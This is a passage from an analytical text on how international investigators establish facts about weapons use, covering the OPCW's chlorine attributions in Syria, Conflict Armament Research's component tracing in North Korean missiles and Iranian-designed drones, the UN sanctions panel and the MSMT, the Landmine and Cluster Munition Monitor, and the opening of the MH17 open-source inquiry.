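| Conclusion | Air force helicopter dropped two chlorine cylinders | Air force helicopter dropped at least one chlorine cylinder |

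The number of files is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence, since some may be copies of others. Kafr Zeita had only 13 samples, but this is less of a concern because the Team took 12 of them from the cylinder itself, which had been in OPCW custody since April 2017. It tested the corrosion, the paint and the remains of a brass valve for signs of chlorine. One gap in the witness evidence is that only five of the 66 witnesses for Douma and three of the 53 for Kafr Zeita were women.

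To find out how the cylinder had reached the site at Kafr Zeita, the Team's experts simulated more than 40,000 trajectories. The cylinder was too large for the improvised rockets common in Syria and bore no sign of a motor. It had also been mounted in a metal cradle with three fins. In 2020 the Team had dated the first such cradles to November 2016, so the one at Kafr Zeita became the earliest known example by a month. The earlier date counted against staging, because a forger would probably have copied a weapon that people already associated with the government. This argument depends on photographs from 2 October 2016, which show the cylinder at the site before the design became common.

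Satellite images helped less, though they established that Hama airbase operated suitable aircraft. They showed four working Mi-8/17 helicopters there on 13 September and five on 5 October. An image from 2 October, the day after the attack, showed two helicopters but was too blurred to identify the model. The evidence that a helicopter from the base flew to Kafr Zeita came mainly from witnesses, including at least five spotters. The Team also received recordings of what were said to be the pilot's radio conversations, but it could not authenticate them.

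Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities promised full access, and in September 2025 they gave the Team documents about the attack, the first time Syria had cooperated with one of the Team's investigations. Documents and at least one witness supported the Team's understanding that the air force had put several helicopters under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite army unit. Outsiders could not have established this detail from videos or satellite images.

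The access came too late to yield much evidence from the site. The Team could not visit Kafr Zeita before finishing its work because of security and logistical problems, and its experts expected to learn little from a visit nine years after the attack. The nearby hospital, for instance, had been in ruins since 2021. Official records may also be incomplete. The OPCW noted that omitting a chemical mission from the flight records would be consistent with the former air force's secrecy. If the air force did omit such missions, a flight's absence from the log is very weak evidence that it did not take place.

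None of this has led the Team to withdraw its earlier attributions, and it cited the Ltamenah and Douma cases as precedents in the 2026 report. In December 2024, medical workers who had publicly denied that a chemical attack took place in Douma told AFP that the Assad government had pressured them to do so. Their retraction removes testimony that Syria and Russia had relied on for more than six years, though it does not prove the Team's account.

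## Tracing weapon components by serial number

The OPCW's investigators identified the Ltamenah bomb from its shape and contents. Missiles and drones also contain hundreds of marked electronic parts, and their manufacturers may still know who bought them. Investigators can use the markings to trace a part from the factory toward the weapon and learn how a state under an embargo gets its supplies.

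Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organization founded in 2011, specializes in this work. CAR reports in *A Case For Tracing* that it has documented more than 600,000 weapons, rounds of ammunition and related items in 28 conflict areas. It publishes data through iTrace, a public database that the EU funds. WCO News lists Germany, Switzerland and Britain among the other early funders, and WTTL, a trade newsletter, also lists the US government.

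CAR uses social media only as background, partly because pictures posted there rarely show the markings inside a weapon. Its teams need to examine the weapon itself to read them.

### From the wreckage to the last lawful owner

Investigators need permission from whoever holds the wreckage to examine it. In Ukraine, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) has worked with the national authorities since 2018, and elsewhere it has inspected weapons held by insurgents. Its investigators photograph the weapon and its parts, record every marking, note the date and place, and ask the people holding the weapon how they obtained it.

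Next the team identifies the maker. A logo on a chip is only a clue, because many chip companies design their products and pay factories in other countries to make them, and some parts are counterfeit. CAR therefore sends a letter, called a trace request, to the apparent maker or its government. In it, CAR provides the markings, photographs and circumstances of the find, and asks who first received the item.

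If the maker names a distributor, CAR asks the distributor the same question and continues from buyer to buyer. Small Arms Survey (2009) describes the aim as following the records forward to the point where the weapon left the legal trade. Identifying the last lawful owner is often more useful than identifying the maker, because the diversion happened when the item left that owner's possession.

CAR also compares many traces. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), written jointly with CAR, reports that hundreds of supply chains from different manufacturers led to a handful of large distributors. A distributor that appears in dozens of chains deserves an inquiry, even though a single suspicious sale may be bad luck.

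### Serial numbers, lot numbers and date codes

A serial number belongs to one item, so a maker with good records can look up that item's sale. Everything made in the same batch shares a lot number, which is as useful as a serial number only if the whole batch went to one customer. If the batch went to fifty customers, any of them could have bought the part.

A date code gives the time of manufacture, sometimes to the week. Nobody can build a weapon before its parts exist, so

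earliest possible assembly date = date of the newest part

Suppose a drone contains parts from 2019, 2021 and March 2023. Somebody assembled it between March 2023 and the date of the attack, possibly much later than March, since the newest part may have spent a year on a shelf or the explosion may have destroyed a newer one. A counterfeit chip with a false date or a part replaced during a repair would make this estimate wrong, so several parts with similar late dates are safer evidence than one.

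Date codes also help investigators check compliance with sanctions. A part made after an export ban began must have left the country after that date, while an older part may have left legally.

### What UN panels do with this evidence

UN sanctions panels trace weapons too. In 2003 the panel on Liberia noticed many Serbian-made Zastava M70 rifles among both government troops and rebels. According to Small Arms Survey (2009), the panel recorded serial numbers from some of the rifles and asked the defense ministry in Belgrade about them.

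This work has no codified standard of proof. A Harvard Law School (2024) primer on these panels and similar bodies describes their working methods, including their evidentiary standards, as ad hoc and flexible. The UN hires the experts as consultants, not staff, to protect their independence. Even so, PassBlue (2018), a news site that covers the UN, reported periodic lapses in evidentiary standards, almost always because of pressure from the Security Council's permanent members.

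A panel can therefore use CAR's findings and decide how much weight to give them. The panel on North Korea faced that decision in 2024 and sent its own experts to inspect the debris.

### The missile that hit Kharkiv

A ballistic missile struck Kharkiv, Ukraine's second-largest city, on 2 January 2024. CAR inspected the rocket motor and tail section on 10 and 11 January. Conflict Armament Research's *Documenting a North Korean missile in Ukraine* (2024) gives four reasons for concluding that North Korea had made it:

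- The devices that move the steering vanes had a distinctive design.
- The bolts at the front of the motor matched official North Korean photographs.
- A barometer label bore a handwritten Korean character.
- Several parts carried the number 112.

The tail was also 110 cm wide, compared with about 95 cm on the Iskander, a similar Russian missile. CAR could not tell from the remains whether the missile was a KN-23 or a KN-24, two closely related North Korean models.

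The number 112 could refer to the February 11 plant, which reportedly assembles these missiles, or to the year 112 in North Korea's Juche calendar, which is 2023. Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missiles produced in 2024 used in Ukraine* (2024) describes parts marked 113 from a missile that struck in August, and CAR read that number as 2024. This showed that 112 was a year, since a number referring to the plant would not go up by one each year.

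Conflict Armament Research returned to the Kharkiv missile debris on 27 January and 1 February to examine the electronics. Its report *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024) counts more than 290 foreign parts of 50 models and links them to 26 companies based in eight jurisdictions. Half the parts had readable date codes, which showed that the missile could not have been assembled before March 2023. Assembly, delivery and launch therefore all took place within about ten months.

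American companies accounted for 75 percent of the parts in this missile. Hayes gives 48 percent for North Korean missiles, based on a different sample. Such percentages depend heavily on which parts survive the impact and which investigators get to see.

Three experts from the UN panel examined the wreckage in April. Reuters' *Exclusive-UN experts say North Korea missile landed in Ukraine's Kharkiv* (2024) quotes their conclusion that the debris came from a missile in the Hwasong-11 series, North Korea's name for the family that includes both models. This was a second inspection, by a separate body, although Ukraine had supplied the debris for both inspections.

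The experts were much more careful about Russia's role. They could not independently establish who had fired the missile or from where (Ukrainska Pravda, 2024). Ukraine's trajectory data pointed to a launch from Russian territory. If Russian forces controlled the missile, the experts reasoned, that launch location "would probably indicate procurement by nationals of the Russian Federation" (quoted in Gwara Media). The Russian state news agency TASS disputed the report, citing a UN source, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *UN experts say debris from North Korean missile found in Ukraine* (2024). The inference is still strong because only Russia was attacking Kharkiv with ballistic missiles, but inspecting the wreckage could not have established it.

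CAR has published a sales trail for navigation parts that it documented in March and September 2024 in three North Korean missiles of the same type. According to Hayes, an EU company confirmed that it had legally exported two kinds of part to a distributor in Hong Kong. The reported customers for the parts from the March inspection were three wholesalers in China. One had taken part in China–North Korea trade shows since at least 2009, and another was also a customer for the parts found in September. The trail ends with the wholesalers, and the records do not show which of them supplied the parts found in the missiles or whether it knew where they were going.

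### One batch of parts in Yemen and Ukraine

Russia began attacking Ukraine with the Shahed 136, an Iranian drone, in autumn 2022, and later produced its own version. Hayes reports on nearly 2,000 parts from 20 of these drones. Conflict Armament Research (CAR) identified the brand of more than 1,400, and all but 15 of those came from companies based outside Russia and Iran.

In 2019 the UN panel on Yemen observed a Japanese-made part in delta-shaped drones used against Saudi Arabia. CAR found the same model of part in the wreckage of a Shahed in Ukraine in 2023 and contacted the manufacturer. With the manufacturer's help, it established that the parts belonged to a single batch, sent in 2017 to a Hong Kong company that was not yet under sanctions. The stated end user was an electronics firm in China.

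Two organizations found these parts in different countries, years apart, so the match would have been hard to stage. But it shows only that both parts passed through the same company, which could have sold them to separate buyers. Given the drones' designs, a shared Iranian supply network is the most likely explanation, but this is still an inference.

Another Shahed shows how fast such a network can be. Ukraine recovered the drone on 22 April 2023, and it contained a voltage converter that a Chinese company had made between 9 and 15 January. The converter went from the factory to a drone assembly line and then to the crash site in at most 103 days.

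Dates also affect whether the transfer was legal. A Security Council resolution restricted Iran's trade in drones with a range of 300 km or more until 18 October 2023, and the Shahed's reported range is up to 2,000 km. The drone recovered in April must have reached Russia before the restrictions expired. A drone with a part from November 2023 must have been assembled after they expired, so its date code would help Iran's defense.

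The links in the two investigations rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Link | Basis |
|---|---|
| North Korea made the Kharkiv missile | Physical inspection by CAR and UN experts |
| Assembly took place in March 2023 or later | Physical inspection of date codes |
| Russia obtained and fired it | Inference, partly from Ukrainian trajectory data |
| An EU company's parts went to Hong Kong, with Chinese wholesalers as reported customers | Company records |
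| A particular wholesaler supplied North Korea | Inference |
| Drones in Yemen and Ukraine contained parts from one batch | Physical inspection, then company records |
| One Iranian network bought both parts | Inference |

### Where tracing stops

Some weapons have markings that are damaged or filed off. The Firearm Blog (2014) shows an iTrace record of a Chinese Type 56 rifle in Sudan with a partly erased serial number. Two missing digits leave 100 possible numbers, but this doesn't prevent investigators from identifying the buyer if all 100 rifles went to the same one.

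Unanswered requests are a bigger problem, because CAR cannot compel anyone to reply. From 2015 to 2019 it sent 3,087 trace requests and received 1,238 formal responses, or 40 percent. If three successive owners each had an independent 40 percent chance of answering, only about 6 percent of traces would get past all three. Seven European states answered more than 95 percent of the time. Completed traces will therefore tend to feature suppliers in cooperative countries, and a state that never replies may appear less involved in supplying components than one that always does.

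Even a willing company may be unable to trace an item. In 30 percent of CAR's attempted traces, the records had been discarded, their retention period had reportedly expired, or the company or state that held them no longer existed. Old rifles are especially hard to trace. Of 2,578 weapons whose age CAR could establish, 71 percent were more than 20 years old, which is the minimum time states are to keep export records under a UN instrument on small arms.

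Electronic parts are newer, but companies make them in enormous quantities and often without serial numbers. In January 2025 CAR traced a relay from a North Korean missile to an EU company. The company said it sold this multipurpose part through several distributors and could not control resale, including online. Tracing is also harder when it leads to Hong Kong, where a company can register without a physical office.

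Access is the hardest limitation to correct for. Ukraine decides which wreckage CAR sees, and it has an interest in proving that Russia uses North Korean missiles. Planting evidence would be difficult, since a forger would need parts whose markings matched the maker's sales records. Selective disclosure is a more realistic concern, as it is with the intelligence that governments give the IAEA. CAR acknowledges that it can document only a portion of what Ukraine recovers.

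Outsiders also have few ways to check CAR's work, because it withholds unique markings from its published pictures as part of its tracing method. Readers have to trust CAR and the manufacturers, at least until another body with access repeats the inspection.

### Why a part's origin does not prove a breach

A third of the parts that CAR documented in Russian missiles and drones carried American brands. Hayes found no evidence that any of the manufacturers had exported such parts directly to Iran or North Korea, or to Russia since the 2022 invasion, or had known before the sale that the parts would end up in weapons. Diversion typically happened later, often at the distributor, so an American brand on a part does not mean that an American company, or the United States, broke an embargo.

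Many of the sales were also legal. US rules class some of these parts as low-technology consumer goods, which exporters can ship without a license unless the destination, buyer or use is prohibited. The brand on a part, whether a voltage converter or an AI chip, is not evidence that the company or its home state was at fault. An investigator would need evidence that the company ignored such a prohibition or obvious warning signs. The case against the state would require evidence that it approved the transfer or failed to take steps that the embargo required.

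The same caution applies to China, because Hayes found no evidence that the Chinese or Hong Kong authorities knew about or took part in the transactions CAR studied. But each trace request warns its recipient, so a company that keeps selling to the same distributor after three such letters can no longer claim ignorance, and neither can a government that received copies. Tracing is therefore often more useful for preventing further sales than for assigning blame.

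The origin of a complete weapon proves much more than the origin of a component. The Security Council has banned North Korea from exporting arms, so a North Korean missile in Ukraine is strong evidence of a breach by both North Korea and the buyer. The only innocent explanations are theft and capture, and neither is plausible here.

### After the UN panel on North Korea

The panel's Kharkiv report was among its last. USAGM's *UN urges de-escalation on Korean peninsula after launch, missiles* records that Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate on 28 March 2024. The mandate expired on 30 April, five days after the report's date. The panel had existed for 15 years and had begun to investigate arms transfers to Russia. Russia maintained that its cooperation with North Korea was lawful.

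In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the panel's work. It had published three reports by September 2026.

MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) alleges that North Korea sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles and as many as 9 million rounds of ammunition in 2024. It attributes both figures to an unnamed "MSMT participating state". It also cites the Open Source Centre, a research group that estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds over a longer period, August 2023 to March 2025. The group counted fewer types of ammunition, which may explain part of the difference. Outsiders can examine the group's estimate more easily because it comes from open sources.

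The evidence on the Kharkiv missile is much better. The MSMT took it largely from CAR, and cited a Reuters article about the UN experts' report for their findings. CAR, the UN experts, Reuters and the MSMT may look like four separate sources, but their evidence comes from only two inspections.

The MSMT's October 2025 report covered hacking and North Korean IT workers abroad. Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* says the MSMT put North Korea's thefts from January to September 2025 at $1.65 billion or more. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) called the report one of the most comprehensive overviews of the subject and noted that it drew on private-sector intelligence, governments and open sources.

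MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work abroad in at least 17 countries. Most of the uncertainty concerns China, where the estimate runs from 20,000 to 70,000. The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) reported only the top of the overall range, "around 100,000".

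Before publishing the labor report, the MSMT notified 35 countries and gave them a chance to respond, which is a useful safeguard. Its treatment of media sources is less convincing. It admits that it cannot independently verify everything in them, but claims high confidence in them because they fit its existing understanding. If some of those articles relied on briefings from the MSMT's member governments, they add no corroboration.

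North Korea has called the MSMT a "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*) and denies that any third party may investigate its dealings with other countries. These objections do not refute the evidence, and the Security Council's sanctions remain binding regardless of who monitors them.

Other states have a more serious complaint. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes some Council members seem to feel that the MSMT lacks the authority of a body with a Council mandate. The UN panel included experts from China and Russia, so experts from North Korea's protectors had accepted any finding the panel agreed on. The MSMT's members are all Western countries or their partners, and they choose what to investigate. Security Council Report suggests that the members could improve the MSMT's credibility by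 admitting more countries and explaining how it works.

The MSMT's findings have still had some effect. In October 2026 its members and the EU welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and workers abroad, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). But the eleven governments do not treat the MSMT as an adequate replacement for the panel. In FCDO's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, they urged the Council to re-establish the panel at its former strength, but Russia could veto this again.

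## The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor as a treaty reporting system

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person touches or comes near them. Its members have never had an official monitoring body comparable to the UN panel that watched North Korea's arms trade for 15 years. Since 1998, a coalition of campaign groups has tracked compliance through a research project now called the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor.

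### Why the treaty has no inspectorate

Governments negotiated the treaty in little more than a year and regarded it mainly as a humanitarian measure. Some wanted inspections, but others feared that an expensive system would delay the ban or keep countries out. Inspection would also have been difficult, since many mines fit in one hand and an army can store thousands in an ordinary shed.

Article 7 of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention requires each member state to report its own stocks, mined areas and progress every year, but many do not. The convention's *Status of implementation of the Convention by States Parties, Progress Report 2024-2025* (2025) lists reports from 79 of the 163 states that owed one in 2025, or 48 percent.

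If one member suspects another of a breach, Article 8 provides a procedure:

1. The state sends a request for clarification, with its evidence, through the UN Secretary-General. The accused state has 28 days to reply.
2. If the reply is missing or unsatisfactory, the requesting state can take the matter to the next meeting of the members. It can also propose a special meeting, which goes ahead if a third of the members agree within 14 days.
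3. The meeting decides whether to pursue the matter, by majority vote if it cannot reach consensus.
4. If the meeting needs more information, a majority can send a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts. The accused state must admit them, but they can stay no longer than 14 days, and no longer than seven at any one site.
5. The meeting considers the mission's report and may ask the state to correct the problem by a deadline.

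The procedure can lead to an inspection, but only if a majority of governments votes for one. Even a special meeting requires the support of 54 of the 162 members. The accused state can avoid these votes by inviting a mission itself.

States usually prefer to handle compliance concerns more quietly, through the small Committee on Cooperative Compliance. According to its *Preliminary Observations* (2025), the committee's mandate is to consider "objectively and informally" whether a concern is potentially credible, and then to clarify it with the state concerned. The committee can make suggestions, but it has no inspectors and cannot compel anyone to answer.

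### How the Monitor produces its reports

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize, set up the Monitor before the Mine Ban Treaty entered into force. The campaign has since merged with the Cluster Munition Coalition, so the Monitor also covers the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many bomblets. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (International Campaign to Ban Landmines, 2025) calls the project the "de facto monitoring regime" for both treaties, but not a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime.

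The Monitor follows an annual cycle. For the 2025 edition, more than a dozen researchers covered over 30 countries between January and October, with help from local campaigners. They interviewed officials and used states' Article 7 reports, speeches at treaty meetings, press reports, social media posts and other groups' investigations. The Monitor runs some field missions but does not send researchers into war zones. It asks governments for clarifications and corrections. Five non-governmental organizations, the editorial team leaders and campaign staff reviewed the text, and the final edit took place in October and November.

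The campaign published that edition on 1 December 2025, the day the treaty's members began their annual meeting in Geneva. *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026* came out six days before a review conference in Laos. Delegates therefore arrive with a new list of allegations, which governments would rather not make against their neighbors themselves. The disadvantage of an annual cycle is that the casualty figures are nearly a year old when they appear.

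### Confirmed, alleged and unclear use

The Monitor signals how sure it is by its choice of words, and the distinctions are clearest from examples.

The Monitor treats use as established when several kinds of evidence agree. In Ukraine it documented at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine that Russian forces had used. Some types also identify the user. Ukraine never stockpiled the PMN-4 and does not possess the POM-3, and markings on a canister found with POM-3 mines showed that it dated from 2021. The PFM-1 is much less informative because both armies have it. A state's stockpile declaration can therefore help attribute mines found years later, if the declaration was true and nobody laid captured mines.

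The Monitor describes use as "alleged" when an interested party makes the claim and the accused state denies it, as with Thailand and Cambodia. It may also confirm that a weapon was used without naming the user. Mines Action Canada (2026), a member of the campaign, reports that *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026* recorded the use of cluster munitions in Mali but did not determine which side was responsible. The same edition treated allegations against Israel, Pakistan, Yemen's Houthi forces and possibly the United States as unconfirmed.

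The Monitor sometimes applies these labels inconsistently. In the 2025 landmine edition, the chapter on use includes Ukraine among the states whose new use of mines the Monitor had "identified", but the summary refers only to "increasing indications" of Ukrainian use on an unclear scale. The evidence consisted largely of posts by soldiers on both sides, and the Monitor could not verify exactly where the mines in its examples had landed. Anyone citing an edition against a state should quote the detailed entry rather than the summary or the press release.

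### Sudan

In 2011 and 2012 the campaign alleged that Sudan's army and a rebel force, the Sudan People's Liberation Army–North, had used antipersonnel mines. Sudan, a party to the treaty, responded by calling for an investigation board made up mainly of non-governmental and civil-society organizations and supervised by the government's own mine action center.

The board questioned residents, military commanders and aid organizations. In February 2016 Sudan gave the committee reports on two areas, Kalimo and Balila, where investigators had worked in October 2015. Both concluded that the army had laid no new mines, as did an internal report on a third area, Heglig. The board could not enter three other places named in the allegations, Jebel Kowa, Heiban and Troji, for security reasons.

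The investigation was a better response than a flat denial, and it shows that a campaign's allegation can lead to fieldwork without a vote under Article 8. But it settled at most half of the case. The board reached areas that the government controlled, was supervised by a government agency, and relied heavily on testimony. In June 2025, more than 13 years after the first claims, the Committee on Cooperative Compliance was still waiting for access to the other three areas. By then Sudan was in a civil war, so physical evidence from 2011 may be impossible to distinguish from later mines.

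### The Thailand–Cambodia border

On 16 July 2025 three Thai soldiers on patrol hit a mine near the disputed border with Cambodia. Both countries belong to the treaty, and Thailand said that Cambodian forces had recently laid the mine. A week later a Thai soldier lost his leg in another explosion, which also injured four others. Four days of fighting followed.

Thailand quickly used the formal procedure, sending the Secretary-General a request for clarification under Article 8 on 24 July, while the fighting was going on. It supplied further information at his request on 22 August. Cambodia replied in October, at least 40 days after Thailand's second submission, although the 28-day limit runs from the day the accused state receives the request. The Secretary-General's office passed the reply to Thailand.

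Cambodia maintained that the mines were old and lay on its own territory, and that nobody had conducted a credible independent investigation. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines set out both sides' claims along with three pieces of evidence:

- The mines were PMN-2s, a Soviet-designed type that Thailand says it neither uses nor stockpiles.
- After the ceasefire, Thai troops reported finding 18 antipersonnel mines at a position that Cambodian forces had occupied. Two were in the ground and 16 in a sack.
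- A mine expert based in Britain, who had worked in Cambodia, examined images taken by the Thai military and Reuters. He judged that the PMN-2s had been in the ground for a few months at most. Cambodia suggested that floods and erosion could make old mines look new, but he did not think floodwater could clean mines and then bury them neatly.

The expert's judgment is good evidence that the mines were new, and it is the hardest evidence for Cambodia to explain, but it doesn't show who laid them. The sack would be strong evidence that Cambodian troops had usable mines, but the Thai army found it, so its value depends on trusting one party to the dispute. Article 8 provides for an independent mission that could examine the mines and the ground and question soldiers on both sides.

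The Monitor was still cautious a year later, when *Landmine Monitor 2026* described mine use on this border as reported but not yet confirmed, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), a press release for the same edition, omits this qualification and includes Cambodia and Thailand among the border conflicts in which mines "were increasingly used".

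Thailand also made a submission to the Committee on Cooperative Compliance. Cambodia was one of the committee's five members that year, alongside Japan, Belgium, Germany and Peru. An informal body of states can work well when a member wants help resolving a problem, but it is badly placed to judge one of its own members.

### Did the committee rely on the Monitor?

The committee's June 2025 paper covers three states with alleged or admitted mine use. It traces the Sudan case to the campaign's allegations and the Ukraine case to a January 2023 Human Rights Watch report. For Yemen, it cites the government's admission that its Republican Guard had used mines in 2011, followed by media reports of new use in 2015. None of the three entries mentions the Monitor.

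The committee therefore relied on the groups behind the Monitor only for leads. It asked each government to investigate and recorded the answers, but did not decide whether the allegations were true.

The Ukrainian case shows how little this can achieve when a state keeps replying. After interviewing more than 100 people around the city of Izium, Human Rights Watch concluded that rockets had scattered PFM mines there while Russia held the city in 2022, causing at least 11 civilian casualties. A UN commission of inquiry also found that Ukrainian forces had likely used such mines in Izium. The committee wrote to Ukraine in February 2023. Ukraine first said it had no information confirming the report, and in April 2024 it said it had found no evidence of a breach. In June 2024 it disclosed a criminal investigation into the use of mines by unidentified soldiers. A year later, the committee was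 still encouraging Ukraine to provide updates.

Treaty bodies are much more direct when a breach requires no investigation. The members' progress report states plainly that Greece and Ukraine are in noncompliance because they missed their deadlines of 2008 and 2010, respectively, for destroying stockpiled mines. Both states had acknowledged the remaining stocks, so nobody had to prove they existed.

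### Casualty counts

The newest editions give these figures:

| | *Landmine Monitor 2026* | *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026* |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 24 November 2026 | 8 September 2026 |
| Killed or injured in 2025 | At least 6,929 | At least 1,063 |
| Rank | Highest since 2020 | Third highest on record |
| Most casualties | Myanmar, 1,891 | Ukraine, at least 927 |
| Civilian share, where known | 84% | 87% |

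Adding the two totals would count some people twice, because the landmine count includes people hurt by unexploded bomblets. They account for 117 of the cluster munition casualties, and the other 946 were casualties of the attacks.

Both totals are minimum counts because many casualties are never recorded. UN News' *Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running* (2025) quotes the Monitor's team lead as saying that it could take years to establish an accurate number of cluster munition casualties in Ukraine.

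The count also depends on how many sources the researchers can reach, so losing access to sources can make a country appear safer than it is. In June 2026 the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* gave 745 casualties for Myanmar, based only on data from the UN children's agency, UNICEF. The final figure, based on several sources, was two and a half times as high.

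Official figures are hard to use as a check on the Monitor's counts. For Nigeria, the Monitor's preliminary count was 296 casualties, taken from a database of conflict events, while the government reported 577. The government's figure exactly matches one in a UN database, so it is probably the same data rather than a separate count. Airstrikes and artillery caused about a third of the incidents in the UN database, and the Monitor excludes casualties from such attacks. If those incidents also accounted for a third of the casualties, removing them would leave about 385, still well above 296. They would have to account for nearly half the casualties to explain the whole gap. This is possible, since one airstrike can injure many people, but the Monitor also calls its own figure conservative.

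Agreement between a government's casualty count and the Monitor's can be equally uninformative. Afghanistan and the Monitor both reported 624 casualties for 2024. Both counts are incomplete, so the exact match most likely means that one used the other's data or that both used a third source.

A mine may have been in the ground for decades, so a casualty is not by itself evidence of a breach. Myanmar and Syria, the two countries with the most casualties, have not joined the treaty.

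### Withdrawals and Ukraine's suspension

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026, all citing the threat from Russia. They were the first states to withdraw. Lithuania had already left the cluster munition convention in March 2025. According to The National, the 2026 edition reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines and that Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028.

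The five states gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, so these plans do not breach the treaty. The Monitor can still report on the new stocks, but treaty members can no longer send Poland a request for clarification.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is in an armed conflict. In July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty until the war ended. It argued that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, which can be grounds for suspension under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

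The Monitor calls the suspension unlawful. Its best arguments come from the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits mines "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and blocks withdrawal in wartime. It would make little sense for the treaty to stop a state at war from leaving but let it stop complying. Several states have also objected formally, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025).

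The Monitor also argues, less convincingly, that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention prevents states from invoking a change of circumstances during armed conflict. Article 73 provides that the convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities, so it leaves the matter open. Ukraine's position still looks wrong, but the Monitor presented a debatable point of law as settled.

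### An advocate as monitor

That mistake supports the most common objection to the Monitor, that an organization campaigning for a ban should not also judge who has broken it. According to a rough transcript in UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), a speaker at the launch of the 2025 edition dismissed Ukraine's "fantasy suspension", language that would disqualify a judge who had not yet heard Ukraine's case.

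Advocacy also affects how the groups present numbers. The Human Rights Watch release opens by linking the 6,929 casualties to new use, production and acquisition of mines. New mines did cause many casualties, but they do not explain most of the increase from 2024 to 2025. Myanmar's published total fell from 2,029 to 1,891 over that period, while Syria's rose from 1,015 to 1,602 as people returned to land that was already contaminated. Syria's increase of 587 is about 90 percent of the net worldwide rise of 650.

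The Monitor replies that it publishes its sources, prints denials and invites corrections, so readers can reject its legal conclusions and still use its facts. It has also accused Ukraine, a treaty member with wide sympathy among the governments that fund the Monitor, which suggests that it isn't only trying to please its allies.

The Monitor's sources are less independent of one another than they appear in the footnotes. Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign, and one of its staff, Mark Hiznay, reviewed the 2025 edition and worked on its chapter about mine use. When the Monitor cites Human Rights Watch on Izium, the two amount to one source, so the UN commission's finding is better corroboration.

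Nine governments and the Holy See funded the 2025 edition. The United States was the only donor outside the treaty, and its money could not go to research on mine use, production or policy. The Monitor still criticized the American transfer of mines to Ukraine, and the 2026 edition listed the United States as a possible user. This is fairly good evidence that donors do not control the content. But the 2025 edition contained no accusations of mine use against the treaty members that funded it, so nobody knows how the Monitor would treat a member donor accused of using mines.

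The Monitor's lack of access is harder to overcome. It has no right to enter a country, examine a minefield or question a soldier, and its coverage is biased because it depends on what others film and report. It grouped reported mine use in several Sahel countries together because there was too little reporting and it could not verify individual incidents. Governments could partly address these limits by voting for a fact-finding mission, which would have the access the Monitor lacks.

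## From social-media posts to a finding against Russia over flight MH17

The inquiry into Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 started with the kind of public material that the Landmine Monitor uses. Police and prosecutors soon took over, and they could examine wreckage, obtain phone records and protect witnesses. Their evidence later supported a criminal judgment in The Hague, a vote by the ICAO Council and a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights.

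The aircraft was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur on 17 July 2014 when a missile hit it over eastern Ukraine at about 16:20 local time, killing all 298 people on board. Pro-Russian separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army there at the time.

### Images of a launcher

The missile came from a Buk, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft system. Its launcher is a tracked vehicle that normally carries four missiles. Photographs and videos that surfaced after the crash show a Buk launcher on a low-loader truck in Donetsk, Makiivka, Zuhres and Torez that day, and then driving on its own tracks in Snizhne. Separatists held all five towns.

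Bellingcat and other online investigators geolocated the images and estimated the time of each from its shadows. The towns lie roughly in a line from west to east, and the estimated times get later in that order. A sequence like this is much harder to fake than a single picture. A phone number on the truck led journalists to its owner in Donetsk, who said separatists had seized the truck.

A post on the Russian social network VKontakte seemed even more incriminating. On the afternoon of the crash, a page that published statements by the separatist commander Igor Girkin announced that the separatists had shot down a Ukrainian military transport plane near Torez. Somebody deleted the post when it became clear that the aircraft was an airliner, but the Internet Archive had already saved a copy. The post was a good lead, but the page was unofficial and its administrators may have repeated a local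 rumor, so it was poor proof that the separatists had shot down the plane.

On 18 July Ukraine's interior minister published a video of a launcher with one missile missing, carried on a similar truck. Russia's defense ministry said the video was filmed in a town under Ukrainian control, citing a billboard in the background. Online investigators matched the billboard and overhead wires to a junction in Luhansk, a separatist-held city on the way to the Russian border. Anyone could repeat that comparison without having to trust the minister, whose government was a party to the war.

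Together, the images place a Buk in the relevant area on the afternoon MH17 was shot down. They do not show it firing, and a missile missing from the launcher could have hit something else or never been loaded.

### The match to a Russian brigade

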